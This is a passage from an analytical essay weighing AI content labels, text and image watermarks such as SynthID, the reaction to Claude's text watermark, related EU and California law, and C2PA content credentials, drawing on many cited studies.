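Von Zezschwitz and colleagues also showed each person a picture of an unfamiliar online shop with a padlock, a neutral settings symbol (the "tune" icon) or no symbol, and asked whether they would probably complete an order. They then showed everyone Chrome's information panel, which stated that the connection was secure, and asked again.

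| Symbol beside the address | All respondents who would order | Those who had mentioned the padlock or its absence | The same people after seeing the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlock | 74% | 89% | 94% |
| Tune icon | 53% | 21% | 78% |
| None | 50% | 17% | 78% |

The shop was the same each time, so the padlock alone raised the share of people willing to order by more than 20 points. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary browsing, because people asked in a survey whether a site is trustworthy look harder than they normally would, and even then only 44% of those who saw the padlock mentioned it.

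The 11% figure became one of Google's reasons for dropping the padlock symbol, though encryption continued as before. The Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023) announced that the tune icon would replace it. Google had already redesigned the padlock in 2016 because people misunderstood it, but the misunderstanding persisted. The post called this harmful because nearly all phishing sites also use HTTPS.

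The browser padlock became more misleading as HTTPS spread. When few sites used HTTPS, the padlock at least distinguished those that protected their traffic, but once free certificates were available, fraudsters could get them as easily as banks. Any sign of safety that dishonest people can easily obtain has this weakness, and wider adoption of the safeguard makes it worse.

### Does labeling some AI content make the rest more believable?

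Labels for AI content usually mark suspect items and leave the rest unmarked, which can make people trust the unmarked items more. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when they attached warnings to some fake news headlines, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate, apparently assuming that those had passed a check. They called this the implied truth effect. The effect was small. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan convert the results of the first experiment to a common 100-point scale, on which a warning lowered belief in the marked headlines by 3.2 points and raised belief in the others by 1.1.

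Pawelczyk and colleagues then tested AI labels on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each person saw twelve posts, six with real news photographs and six with images made or altered with AI. Two groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading", and a third group saw none. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened. The labels lowered ratings of the labeled images by about 9 points out of 100 and raised ratings of the unlabeled ones by about 2.

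Part of that increase was justified. Six of the twelve images involved AI, but only three of the nine unlabeled ones did, so the absence of a label raised the chance that an image was real from 50% to 67%. Participants didn't know those proportions, and their ratings weren't probabilities, but an increase of 2 points doesn't look excessive. The increase also seemed larger for real photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabeled AI images (1.1 points, which could be chance), although the study was too small to confirm the difference.

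*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer mistake. In its experiment, 1,354 people in the US and EU saw 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI-made or human-made images. Labels helped slightly when a false claim came with an AI-made image. People rejected 84.9% of these claims when the image had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But people who saw labels on some posts also became more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made images.

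An AI label gives no information about such a post, since a genuine photograph can accompany a lie. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that people expected the platform to label every false claim, or that the labels drew attention away from older kinds of deception. Overall, the groups that saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They scored 0.41 on a scale where zero means guessing, compared with 0.47 for the group without labels, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

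*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the largest experiments on this question, two surveys with 11,044 participants in total. They found that partial labeling made unlabeled content seem more authentic. But *It Works When It Works*, by Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, found a total effect close to zero. Labels suggested that later unlabeled AI images were authentic, but they also reminded people that fakes exist and made them more skeptical of everything. These two effects roughly canceled out. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite an experiment on headlines that found no such spillover to unlabeled content.

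The implied truth effect therefore probably applies to AI images, but it is small and may not occur in every setting. How much harm it does depends on the share of AI images that are labeled. Based on figures from Pawelczyk and colleagues, a label lowers belief in an AI image about five times as much as the effect raises belief in an unlabeled one, so labels would lower average belief in AI images if the platform labeled more than about 17% of them. This estimate is rough because the boost to unlabeled images might grow as people came to expect labels.

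The estimate also assumes that AI images are labeled at random. Images from deceivers who avoid marks would always get the boost, no matter how many harmless images the platform labels.

### Do labels make AI content less persuasive?

Labels often change what people think of a source without changing how much it influences them. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most of those who saw a label believed it, but the message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

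*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similar result in a representative sample of UK adults. An AI label lowered readers' ratings of an article's accuracy but didn't reduce their support for the policy the article discussed.

The same thing happened when people talked to a chatbot. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them, and some saw a warning about the flattery. Those who saw the warning trusted the chatbot a little less and were slightly less likely to want to use it again, but the warning had little effect on how far they followed its advice.

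These results are compatible with the experiments on images. A news photograph persuades people because it seems to be evidence that something happened, and an AI label undermines that evidence. An argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, so learning that an AI wrote it gives readers little reason to reject it. AI labels should therefore be more useful against fake pictures than against mass-produced political arguments. But labels don't always work on pictures either. In Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong's experiments, labels convinced people that an AI had made an image but had no effect on whether they thought it was true.

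### Genuine material that people dismiss as fake

Labels can also make people trust too little. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people believed true claims less when the accompanying image had an AI label, and the surveys with 11,044 participants found the same for political news posts. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research that linked skepticism about labeled headlines to readers' assumption that an AI had done all the work.

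According to The Debrief, a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* with more than 400 participants found that AI labels on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information seem less credible. Most other experiments found that labels made false posts less believable, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

People also suspect genuine material that has no label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many readers thought the real photograph was synthetic. Readers who thought their image was synthetic, rightly or wrongly, were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter or to rate the outlet highly. Some of them may have already disliked the outlet and been quicker to suspect its pictures. Labels on the AI images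 reduced this gap modestly but did little to correct mistaken beliefs.

Suspicion of this kind seems to depend on people expecting a mixture of human and AI work, which is the situation partial adoption produces. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented identical human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or an AI. Attributing the profiles to an AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing some of each kind.

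Wrong labels do more direct damage. Meta first labeled images on its platforms "Made with AI", then hurriedly changed the wording to "AI Info" after people complained that their own photographs had been flagged. Klyman and DiResta forecast that propagandists would put counterfeit marks on real pictures, and this has some support. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite work by Hameleers and Marquart in which maliciously applied misinformation labels reduced the credibility of authentic content. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' own experiment, wrongly labeling a third of the human-made images had no clear effect on how people judged the claims beside them, perhaps because each participant saw only a few.

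Some of this harm falls on creators who disclose their use of AI. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which people engaged less with AI-labeled content and warns that this could discourage disclosure. If it does, the creators who adopt a voluntary label would mainly be those who don't mind losing some of their audience.

### Do protected people take more risks?

Schneier's warning that people who feel protected become less careful is a version of an older idea called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously, and researchers have disputed the size of the effect ever since. If weak AI safeguards had the same effect, a safeguard could increase harm even when everybody understood what it did.

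The most direct test of this effect for a security protection is *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy* (Ma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2019). The researchers sent a fake phishing email to 266 IT staff at a university, some with an HTTPS link and some with an unencrypted one. Among people who opened the email, 72% of those sent the HTTPS link followed it, compared with 60% of those sent the unencrypted link. Of the people who reached the fake login page, 58.0% entered a password on the HTTPS version and 55.6% on the unencrypted version. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Only a little over half of the recipients detectably opened the email, so the test was too small to rule the effect in or out.

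The far larger Chrome experiment does not support risk compensation, since people who lost the EV badge behaved no more cautiously. The padlock survey found that people were more willing to buy when they saw a sign of protection, but it measured only what they said they would do. Google's XSS Auditor provides some evidence about professionals, though only from testimony. Security staff said they struggled to persuade developers to fix flaws that the filter seemed to stop.

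The experiments on AI labels point to a different mistake. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels changed which posts people believed, because participants took a label to mean "false" and its absence to mean "true". Labels didn't make people more confident or more inclined to believe posts in general. There is much better evidence for this kind of false assurance, which comes from misreading a sign, than for risk compensation.

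An owner might have to remove a weak safeguard if the protection itself made people careless. But if people are misreading a sign of the protection, the owner can change or hide the sign and leave the protection running, as Chrome did with both of its symbols.

### Changing what people see

Neutral wording is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used the plain black-on-white text "AI-Generated", and people still took it as a judgment on whether the claim was true. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and the more pointed "Misleading", and suggest that people treat any label as a general signal for caution. They contrast this with an American experiment in which "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated" did. Stronger wording can therefore work better, but it may be untrue of a harmless image.

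More detailed labels don't help much either. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested 105 people, who found longer labels more transparent but engaged with the posts just as much. Explaining the system may not be enough, since *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy.

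People also keep relying on a system when they suspect it makes mistakes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues labeled every AI image correctly for one group, yet 67% of that group thought they had seen unlabeled AI images. People who saw labels still used them to judge the claims. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a more direct test, which tells half of its participants that the detection system misses some AI content and wrongly labels some human work.

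Warnings may work better than badges. Thompson and colleagues recommended full-page warnings for dangerous sites, based on earlier research, after 14 variations on badges and web addresses had failed to improve people's understanding. Their slides gave the example of a car dashboard, which has a "check engine" light but no "engine OK" light. A browser is well placed to follow this advice because it can always detect an unencrypted connection, so users can rely on the absence of that warning. A platform looking for AI images will miss many of them, and putting warnings on only the ones it finds produces the implied truth effect.

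The remedy with the best experimental support is to label trustworthy items as well. Pennycook and colleagues added a "Verified" label to some headlines in one condition, and according to Pawelczyk and colleagues this removed the implied truth effect, presumably because unlabeled items no longer looked approved. YouTube already shows "Captured with a camera" in the description of videos whose content credentials support it. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label on images. Such labels would need to be hard to fake, or untrustworthy items would carry them too, as happened with the browser padlock.

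A check that finds nothing could also report "unknown" instead of leaving a blank that looks like approval. The arithmetic of missing marks supports this, but no published experiment appears to have compared the two displays for AI content. The padlock survey suggests that the change would have a drawback. When a neutral icon replaced the padlock, fewer people were willing to order from a legitimate shop, and most of those who had noticed the change were reassured only after reading the panel. In that survey, 40% chose the neutral icon when asked where they would click to learn more. But in the Chrome experiment, unprompted users without the EV badge opened that panel on only 0.02% of page loads, so an explanation that people must click to see would reach very few of them.

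## Are watermarks on AI output worth keeping?

Invisible watermarks avoid much of the confusion that labels cause because readers don't see them. But they have no effect until somebody runs a detector. Their value depends on how often detectors find them, how much AI output carries them, and what people do with the results. Detectors find watermarks in images far more reliably than in text, so the two need to be assessed separately.

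### How SynthID-Text works

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude both mark text with versions of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described in detail. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. SynthID-Text changes only how the model picks:

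1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to get a number, the seed.
2. From the seed it works out a series of scores for each candidate token. Each score is 0 or 1, and to anyone without the key the scores look like coin tosses.
3. It draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities (the same token can come up more than once) and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first score wins each pair, and a random choice settles ties.
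4. The winners meet in a second round, where their second scores count, and so on until one candidate remains. The model writes that token.

A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate each token's chance of winning without drawing them all.

To check a passage, someone with the key recomputes the scores of every token and averages them. Human writing averages about 0.5, because the writer knew nothing about the scores. Watermarked text averages higher, because the watermarking process favored high-scoring tokens.

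Watermarked text scores further above human writing when the model has more choice over the next token. In the simplest tournament, with one round and two candidates, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time if the candidates are different tokens, because it scores 0 only when both do. If they are the same token, it scores 1 half the time. The average score is therefore 0.5 + d/4, where d is the chance that the two candidates differ. If a model is equally likely to write "overcast" or "grey", d is one half and the average is 0.625. If it is 99% sure that "Mathematica" comes after "Principia", d is about 2% and the average is 0.505, barely above the 0.5 for human writing.

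Short passages are hard to judge because chance affects their averages more. Suppose marked text averages 0.55 in this one-round version. To wrongly flag only 1% of human passages, a detector must require an average of about 0.58 at 200 tokens, and most marked passages fall short. At 800 tokens the threshold drops to about 0.54, and most marked passages exceed it. Extra rounds add evidence for each token, but later rounds add less because each round uses up some of the choice among possible next tokens.

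The tournament doesn't push the model toward odd words. Every candidate comes from the model's own probabilities, and when candidates compete in pairs, each token keeps its original chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible keys. Matches of three or more candidates leave a stronger mark but lower the quality of the text somewhat. Even with pairs, answers to a repeated prompt become more alike because the key stays the same.

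### What the text mark costs and how often detectors find it

Some of the angriest criticism of Claude's watermark was about its effect on the writing. 404 Media's *Anthropic's Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* complained that AI companies see words as interchangeable, and Gruber called it unacceptable to give up any clarity for a hidden signal.

Watermarking caused almost no measured loss in quality. Google sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and compared about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which could be due to chance. Raters who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side didn't prefer either kind. Google ran both tests on its own product, so outsiders couldn't check the larger test.

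Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran an independent test in *Watermarks Without Verification*. Nobody outside Anthropic can turn off Claude's watermark for comparison, so the researchers applied the public version of SynthID-Text to two small open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended prompts three times: once with the watermark, once without it using the same random seed, and once without it using a different seed. Comparing the two unwatermarked answers showed how much ordinary runs differ.

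Watermarking changed prose no more than using a different random seed did. Another model compared marked and unmarked answers, rated most pairs as ties, and preferred the marked answers 50.1% of the time for Gemma and 51.5% for Llama. On 364 programming problems, Gemma's marked code was as good as its unmarked code, but watermarking lowered the correctness of Llama's code by about three points.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
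|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| Correct programs, with the mark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Correct programs, without the mark | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Separating marked from unmarked code (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detection rates, which assume that the detector wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages, are low for a method that companies now use to meet a legal duty. According to the United Nations University, the EU's code of practice does not cover text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. At that length, this detector missed three in five marked passages, even though nobody was trying to evade it.

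Deployed detectors could be better or worse than this. Nemecek and colleagues used the plain average, whereas Google also distributes a trained detector, and Anthropic may use stronger settings than the default. But Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, which leaves less room for a watermark, and Claude and Gemini are far more advanced than either test model.

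Detecting the watermark in code is close to hopeless. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples matched character for character with and without the watermark, and most were too short to judge. On this evidence, the difficulty of detection is a greater problem than the damage critics feared the watermark would do to Claude's code. Anthropic says that it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required and that code generally carries less of it.

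Translating or fully rewriting marked text removes the watermark. OpenAI found in tests of its own text watermark that editing can weaken it (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A text watermark therefore mostly catches long prose that someone has pasted without much change.

### Marks in images, video and audio

Image watermarks work differently. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system, in which one neural network makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture and a second network checks for them. Because the mark is added afterward, the system works with any image generator. The mark can also carry a short hidden message, which Google uses to serve different models and users.

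Watermarks are easier to detect in images than in text because an image has far more room for a signal than a paragraph does. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites Google's tests of the version it offers to partners. After the most damaging edit tested, the detector found 99.72% of marks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The next best method found 83.37% of marks. A flag from Google's detector therefore multiplies the odds that an image is marked by about 1,000, compared with less than 60 for a flag on 400 tokens of prose in the test by Nemecek and colleagues.

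Google tested how well its own watermark survives editing, and it chose the edits. Journalists have found that simple changes can defeat detectors in practice. EBU Spotlight (2026), the verification service of the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026, in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that heavy cropping can destroy its watermark, Content Seal. Gowal and colleagues concede that perfect security is impossible and say they tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

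### How much AI output carries a mark

Google says more than 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID marks (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). In May 2026 the figure was just over 100 billion. These totals don't show what share of AI images and videos is marked, because nobody knows how many exist or how many of the marks have survived.

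Since October 6, 2026, anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or sound clip to Google's detector. It recognizes marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Apple as joining soon. This is progress on partial adoption, because OpenAI is one of Google's main rivals and a viewer no longer has to guess which of the two companies' detectors to try.

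Many other tools are outside the scheme. Meta and TikTok have their own marks and detectors, so checking one picture thoroughly means uploading it to several detectors. Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* notes that many open-source and independently trained models add no mark.

Google's detector reports either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", and Google warns in the help text that the second result doesn't rule out AI. Rijo found no published accuracy rates for the detector. Reporting the second result as "unknown" would be clearer.

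#### Google's optional visible marks

In August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermarks from its AI content, while the invisible SynthID mark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The one advantage of visible marks over SynthID is that people notice them without a detector. But anyone can crop or paint them out, and Gowal and colleagues consider them ineffective now that neural networks can erase them. They also have the side effects of other labels, including slightly raising trust in pictures without one.

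Google has in effect retired the compulsory version of the weaker mark and kept the stronger one, so viewers now learn that an image is AI-generated only if somebody checks it. Google says people make about a million checks a day. If its totals for May and October are right, its tools and its partners' tools marked roughly 570 million new items a day between those months. Individuals will never check more than a tiny fraction of them. Platforms could check every upload automatically, but the public portal forbids bulk checks by software, so they would need a separate arrangement with Google.

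### What the law requires, and who complies

Two laws now limit providers' freedom to retire watermarks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires providers to mark AI output and make it detectable as AI-generated. Providers with older systems had until December 2 to comply. California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2, for AI providers with at least a million monthly users in the state. Both laws call for a detector that the public can use. California's law covers images, video and audio but not text.

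The EU's code of practice explains how companies can meet Article 50 and accepts watermarks as one technique among others. Of its roughly 190 signatories, only 82 signed the part that commits them to building a detector, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The EU rules also require providers to forbid users from removing the marks, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. If the code proves inadequate, the European Commission can impose binding common rules.

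A company that serves Europe could therefore swap one marking method for another but couldn't stop marking. The law doesn't settle how well the method has to work. A study that the European Commission (2026) published in May derived five tests from Article 50, including how well a mark resists editing and how hard it is to forge, and called existing techniques for text promising. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50 doesn't require anyone independent to check whether a company's mark passes such tests. (Nemecek and Ayday also co-wrote the 2025 position paper that warned of "symbolic compliance".)

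Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS then checked compliance among thirteen providers large enough to fall under the California law, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe, Midjourney and TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that correctly identified every image from the company's own AI tool. The other five detectors weren't necessarily useless, since a single miss was enough to fail that standard. But the task was easy, because each detector only had to recognize its own company's marks.

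Missing detectors are a bigger problem than imperfect ones. A watermark doesn't protect people outside the company if none of them can check for it, however well it survives editing. Regulators can fix this more easily than the other gaps, because a company can build a detector for its own mark with ordinary engineering, and both laws already require it.

### The reaction to Claude's text watermark

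Anthropic's mark applies worldwide because, the company said, it didn't yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. Users can't turn it off. By early December 2026, Anthropic had extended the mark to older models, back to Claude Opus 3. On six of those models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

Within days, the announcement drew a backlash that Nemecek and colleagues describe as the largest real-world test so far of how the public responds to AI watermarks. Thousands of people joined the online discussions, and some canceled their subscriptions. More than ten thousand people bookmarked a removal tool in its first week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. Some users complained that the mark was so easy to remove that it was useless, while others said it was inescapable and would let Anthropic track them.

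Outsiders can test very little of this on Claude itself. They can check the text for hidden characters and count the tokens they pay for, and Anthropic's claim that the mark adds neither has held up. They would need matched answers from Claude with and without the mark to test Anthropic's claim about quality, and a detector that reports a score to measure how easily people can remove the mark. Anthropic could provide both with little effort.

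The privacy claim is harder to settle. The published method puts no information about the user into the text, and Anthropic says the same of its own version. But a company could give every customer a different key and trace a text to its source by checking which key matched. This text would look the same as text marked with one shared key. Neither Anthropic nor its critics can prove their case without an audit of the keys, and Nemecek and colleagues found that no institution exists to do one.

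They blame the backlash more on this lack of verification than on the watermark itself. The lack of verification probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation. Google had been marking Gemini's text by the same method since 2024, also without outside audits, and few people objected. Many of Claude's users are programmers, and fear for their code may have done as much as secrecy to start the backlash.

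#### OpenAI's narrower rollout

OpenAI built a text watermark years ago but did not release it. One reason was the fear of losing customers, which Aaronson described. OpenAI also said in 2024 that even a low false-positive rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text, and that detection would most hurt non-native speakers who rely on AI for help with writing.

OpenAI changed its policy on October 5, 2026, with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. It now marks eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, but only for users in the EU. Business customers who use its models through the API can opt in anywhere (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI calls the system textGrain and is giving researchers access to its detector first.

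An American who dislikes marked text can therefore switch from Claude to ChatGPT. The EU's rules remove the competitive disadvantage of marking text within the EU, but Anthropic is accepting that disadvantage everywhere else. If Anthropic finds a reliable way to limit its mark by region, it will have a commercial reason to do so.

Few people can check either company's text. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers, schools and some other groups. Stellman (2026) pointed out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people had no way to test a passage in late November. Limited access makes it harder for attackers to test rewrites against the detector, but it leaves a writer who disputes a result dependent on the company that produced it. Google's portal is a reasonable compromise for images because it is open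 to the public but has a daily limit and bans automated checks.

### Exposing fakes and proving authorship

Watermarks are more likely to expose pictures that people post as jokes or for attention than deliberate deceptions, because deceivers can avoid them. There is much better published evidence on how much content companies watermark than on how many deceptions the watermarks reveal. Google reports the number of marked items and daily checks, but those figures don't show how many checks exposed a deception. EBU Spotlight's comparison of detectors for newsrooms describes images that the detectors missed, but no deception that a watermark exposed. It recommends detectors for an initial check, followed by traditional verification. The case for image watermarks as a defense against fakes therefore rests mostly on their accuracy and low cost, not on a record of fakes caught.

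#### Watermarks in court

Evidence in court must meet a higher standard than a newsroom's first check. Under the *Daubert* criteria, US federal judges consider whether a scientific method can be tested, whether experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it. Researchers applied these criteria to SynthID-Text and two older text watermarks and concluded that none, as tested, was reliable enough for court. The detectors missed most marked text even before anyone edited it, and rewriting removed the marks.

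Those two failures matter less in court than they might seem to. A missed mark leaves a party without a piece of evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone. It is a more serious problem that no company has published how often its deployed detector wrongly flags human writing, so a judge couldn't tell how much weight to give a positive result. The researchers used public code, and a company's own detector might do better, but courts can't assume so.

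A correct positive result may also prove less than it appears to. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press office that uses Claude to tidy, translate or format a release written by a person could leave an AI watermark on it. Anthropic says a light proofread may leave too little of the mark to detect, but a translation carries the full mark because Claude chooses every word. The detector would not distinguish a student who writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it from one who asks Claude for the whole essay.

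The law firm ArentFox Schiff expects watermarks to be used as evidence in disputes over authorship. These disputes can affect copyright because the US Copyright Office requires applicants to disclose AI-generated material. Watermarks could be useful alongside drafts, editing histories and testimony, but they are too weak to decide a case or a university disciplinary hearing on their own. Even if a detector wrongly flagged only 1% of human writing, a school that relied on it alone to check 1,000 honest essays would accuse about ten students.

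### A verdict for each use

| Use | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where an image, video or sound clip came from | Keep, and repair by adding detectors and partners | Independent tests with far worse error rates than Google's |
| Clearing an image as genuine | Don't use | Nearly universal marking, which open models make unlikely |
| Estimating how much AI text a large collection contains | Keep | Error rates that companies never publish |
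| Judging one person's writing | Demote to a reason for asking questions | Published error rates and a way to appeal |
| Tracing AI-written code | Replace where the law allows | A method that works on predictable text |
| Visible marks on images | Leave optional | Evidence that they stop more deception than they cause |

Image, video and audio watermarks are clearly worth keeping. They cost little, they survive most ordinary edits, and detecting one is strong evidence that an item is AI-generated. They also have the two advantages that helped weak protections survive in software security. Regulators can require them, and they can be improved, since each partner that joins Google's detector lets one check cover more of the world's AI images. But newsrooms and platforms should ignore a check that finds no watermark, no matter how many billions of items Google has marked.

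Text watermarks are worth keeping for uses that don't single anyone out. Suppose a researcher checks a large collection of 400-token passages with a detector that finds 57% of marked passages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If it flags 10% of the collection, the true share of marked passages is about 16%, because (10 − 1) / (57 − 1) is 0.16. Errors on individual passages don't harm any writer. An AI developer could also use its own watermark to keep its models' output out of future training data, which would benefit that developer even if nobody else used watermarks.

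Teachers and employers shouldn't accuse anybody based on a text watermark. Unlike classifiers that guess from style, a watermark detector uses a key to look for a specific pattern, so it doesn't penalize people for plain or formulaic English. A detected mark is a fair reason to ask a student how they wrote an essay, and the student may answer that Claude translated it. Anthropic could make such conversations fairer by publishing its detector's error rates and having the detector report scores, neither of which would reveal its key.

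The case for watermarks is weakest for code. Detection is near chance, and watermarking lowered correctness by about three points in one of the two models tested. The EU's marking duty also covers code, so a company can't exempt it there. But colleagues would learn more from a note in the project's change history that names the AI tool than from a watermark. Such a note is easy to delete, so it would help only teams that want to know which tool wrote their code.

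## Are content credentials worth keeping when platforms drop or ignore them?

Content credentials can record who took a photograph and how it was edited, with a signature that exposes tampering. A watermark can show that an image probably came from an AI model, but it doesn't carry that history. But credentials are much easier to lose than a good image watermark. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths strip them.

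### How a record works

According to *Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025), each content credentials record, called a manifest, consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. The assertions are statements about the file, such as how someone made or edited it. The claim ties them together, and the signature protects the whole record against changes.

Every record must list actions, such as "created" or "edited", and include a hard binding, which ties the record to one exact file. To make the binding, the software computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's data. The code comes out differently if anyone changes the data. The signer then signs the record and attaches a certificate like a secure website's, but issued to a company or device.

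To check the record, software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on C2PA's trust list. The record stops being valid when the certificate expires, unless the signer got a timestamp from an independent service proving that the record existed on a certain date.

If an editor crops a signed photograph in software that supports C2PA, the software checks the old record and stores it inside a new one as an "ingredient". It adds the crop to the list of actions, computes a new hash and signs the new record. A picture can therefore carry its history from the camera through a photo agency to a newspaper. Ingredients can also be clips within a longer video or a prompt given to an AI model.

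An ordinary upload breaks a picture's content credentials. Social platforms make smaller, more compressed copies of each picture, and although a copy looks the same, its data no longer matches the original hash. Many systems discard the metadata altogether. In Goedecke's example, a signed image loses its record when someone sends it as a Facebook message and downloads it again. A platform could preserve the history by signing a new record for each copy, but it would have to change how it processes every upload. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard does not protect against someone removing the record completely.

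### Recovering a lost record

C2PA's remedy for dropped credentials is the durable credential. The signer stores a copy of the record in an online repository, and a viewer finds it using a watermark or fingerprint that survives in the picture. The watermark is invisible and carries an identifying number. The fingerprint is a compact description of how the picture looks, which software computes without adding anything to the file.

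Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how often this works. They work for a company that makes provenance software, but the company developed none of the methods they tested. They put watermarked files through dozens of changes, including compression, cropping, rotation and pasting into screenshots, and counted how often the watermark, or the best fingerprint licensed for commercial use, still worked.

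| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | 92% | 64% | 92% |

The video watermark had an easier test than the others. The researchers checked whether it matched a record they already expected, which doesn't prove that it could find the right record in a large repository.

For images, the second method added only 7 points because the two often failed on the same copies. If they had failed independently, at least one would have worked on 85% of copies, so the correlation between their failures was about 0.7. Large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, and pasting the picture into a screenshot defeated both. But fingerprints survived compression and resizing almost perfectly, which account for much of what platforms do to uploads. Durable credentials should therefore repair most accidental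 losses on platforms that check for them, but do little for screenshots.

Recovery also creates a risk of attaching the wrong record to a picture. The image watermark's detector returned a valid-looking number for 2.7% of unmarked test copies, so a service has to check each number against its repository. Fingerprint errors increase with the size of the repository. The researchers set the image fingerprints to allow one false match in ten million comparisons, so looking up an unregistered image among ten million stored pictures would produce one false match on average.

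Attackers can also make an image match the wrong record. The researchers made 60% of unrelated images match a chosen record under one leading fingerprint, using changes too small to notice, but the attack mostly failed against older and simpler fingerprints. They conclude that a match should only point to a possible record, which somebody then has to confirm.

### What happens between the AI tool and the label

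A viewer sees a label only if the AI tool writes a record, the platform reads it before processing destroys it, and the platform displays the result. Indicator tested this whole process in October 2025 by publishing 516 AI images and videos on five large platforms, which correctly labeled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best on images, labeling 55% correctly. Google and Meta regularly missed output from their own AI tools, and TikTok labeled only content made with its in-app tool. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

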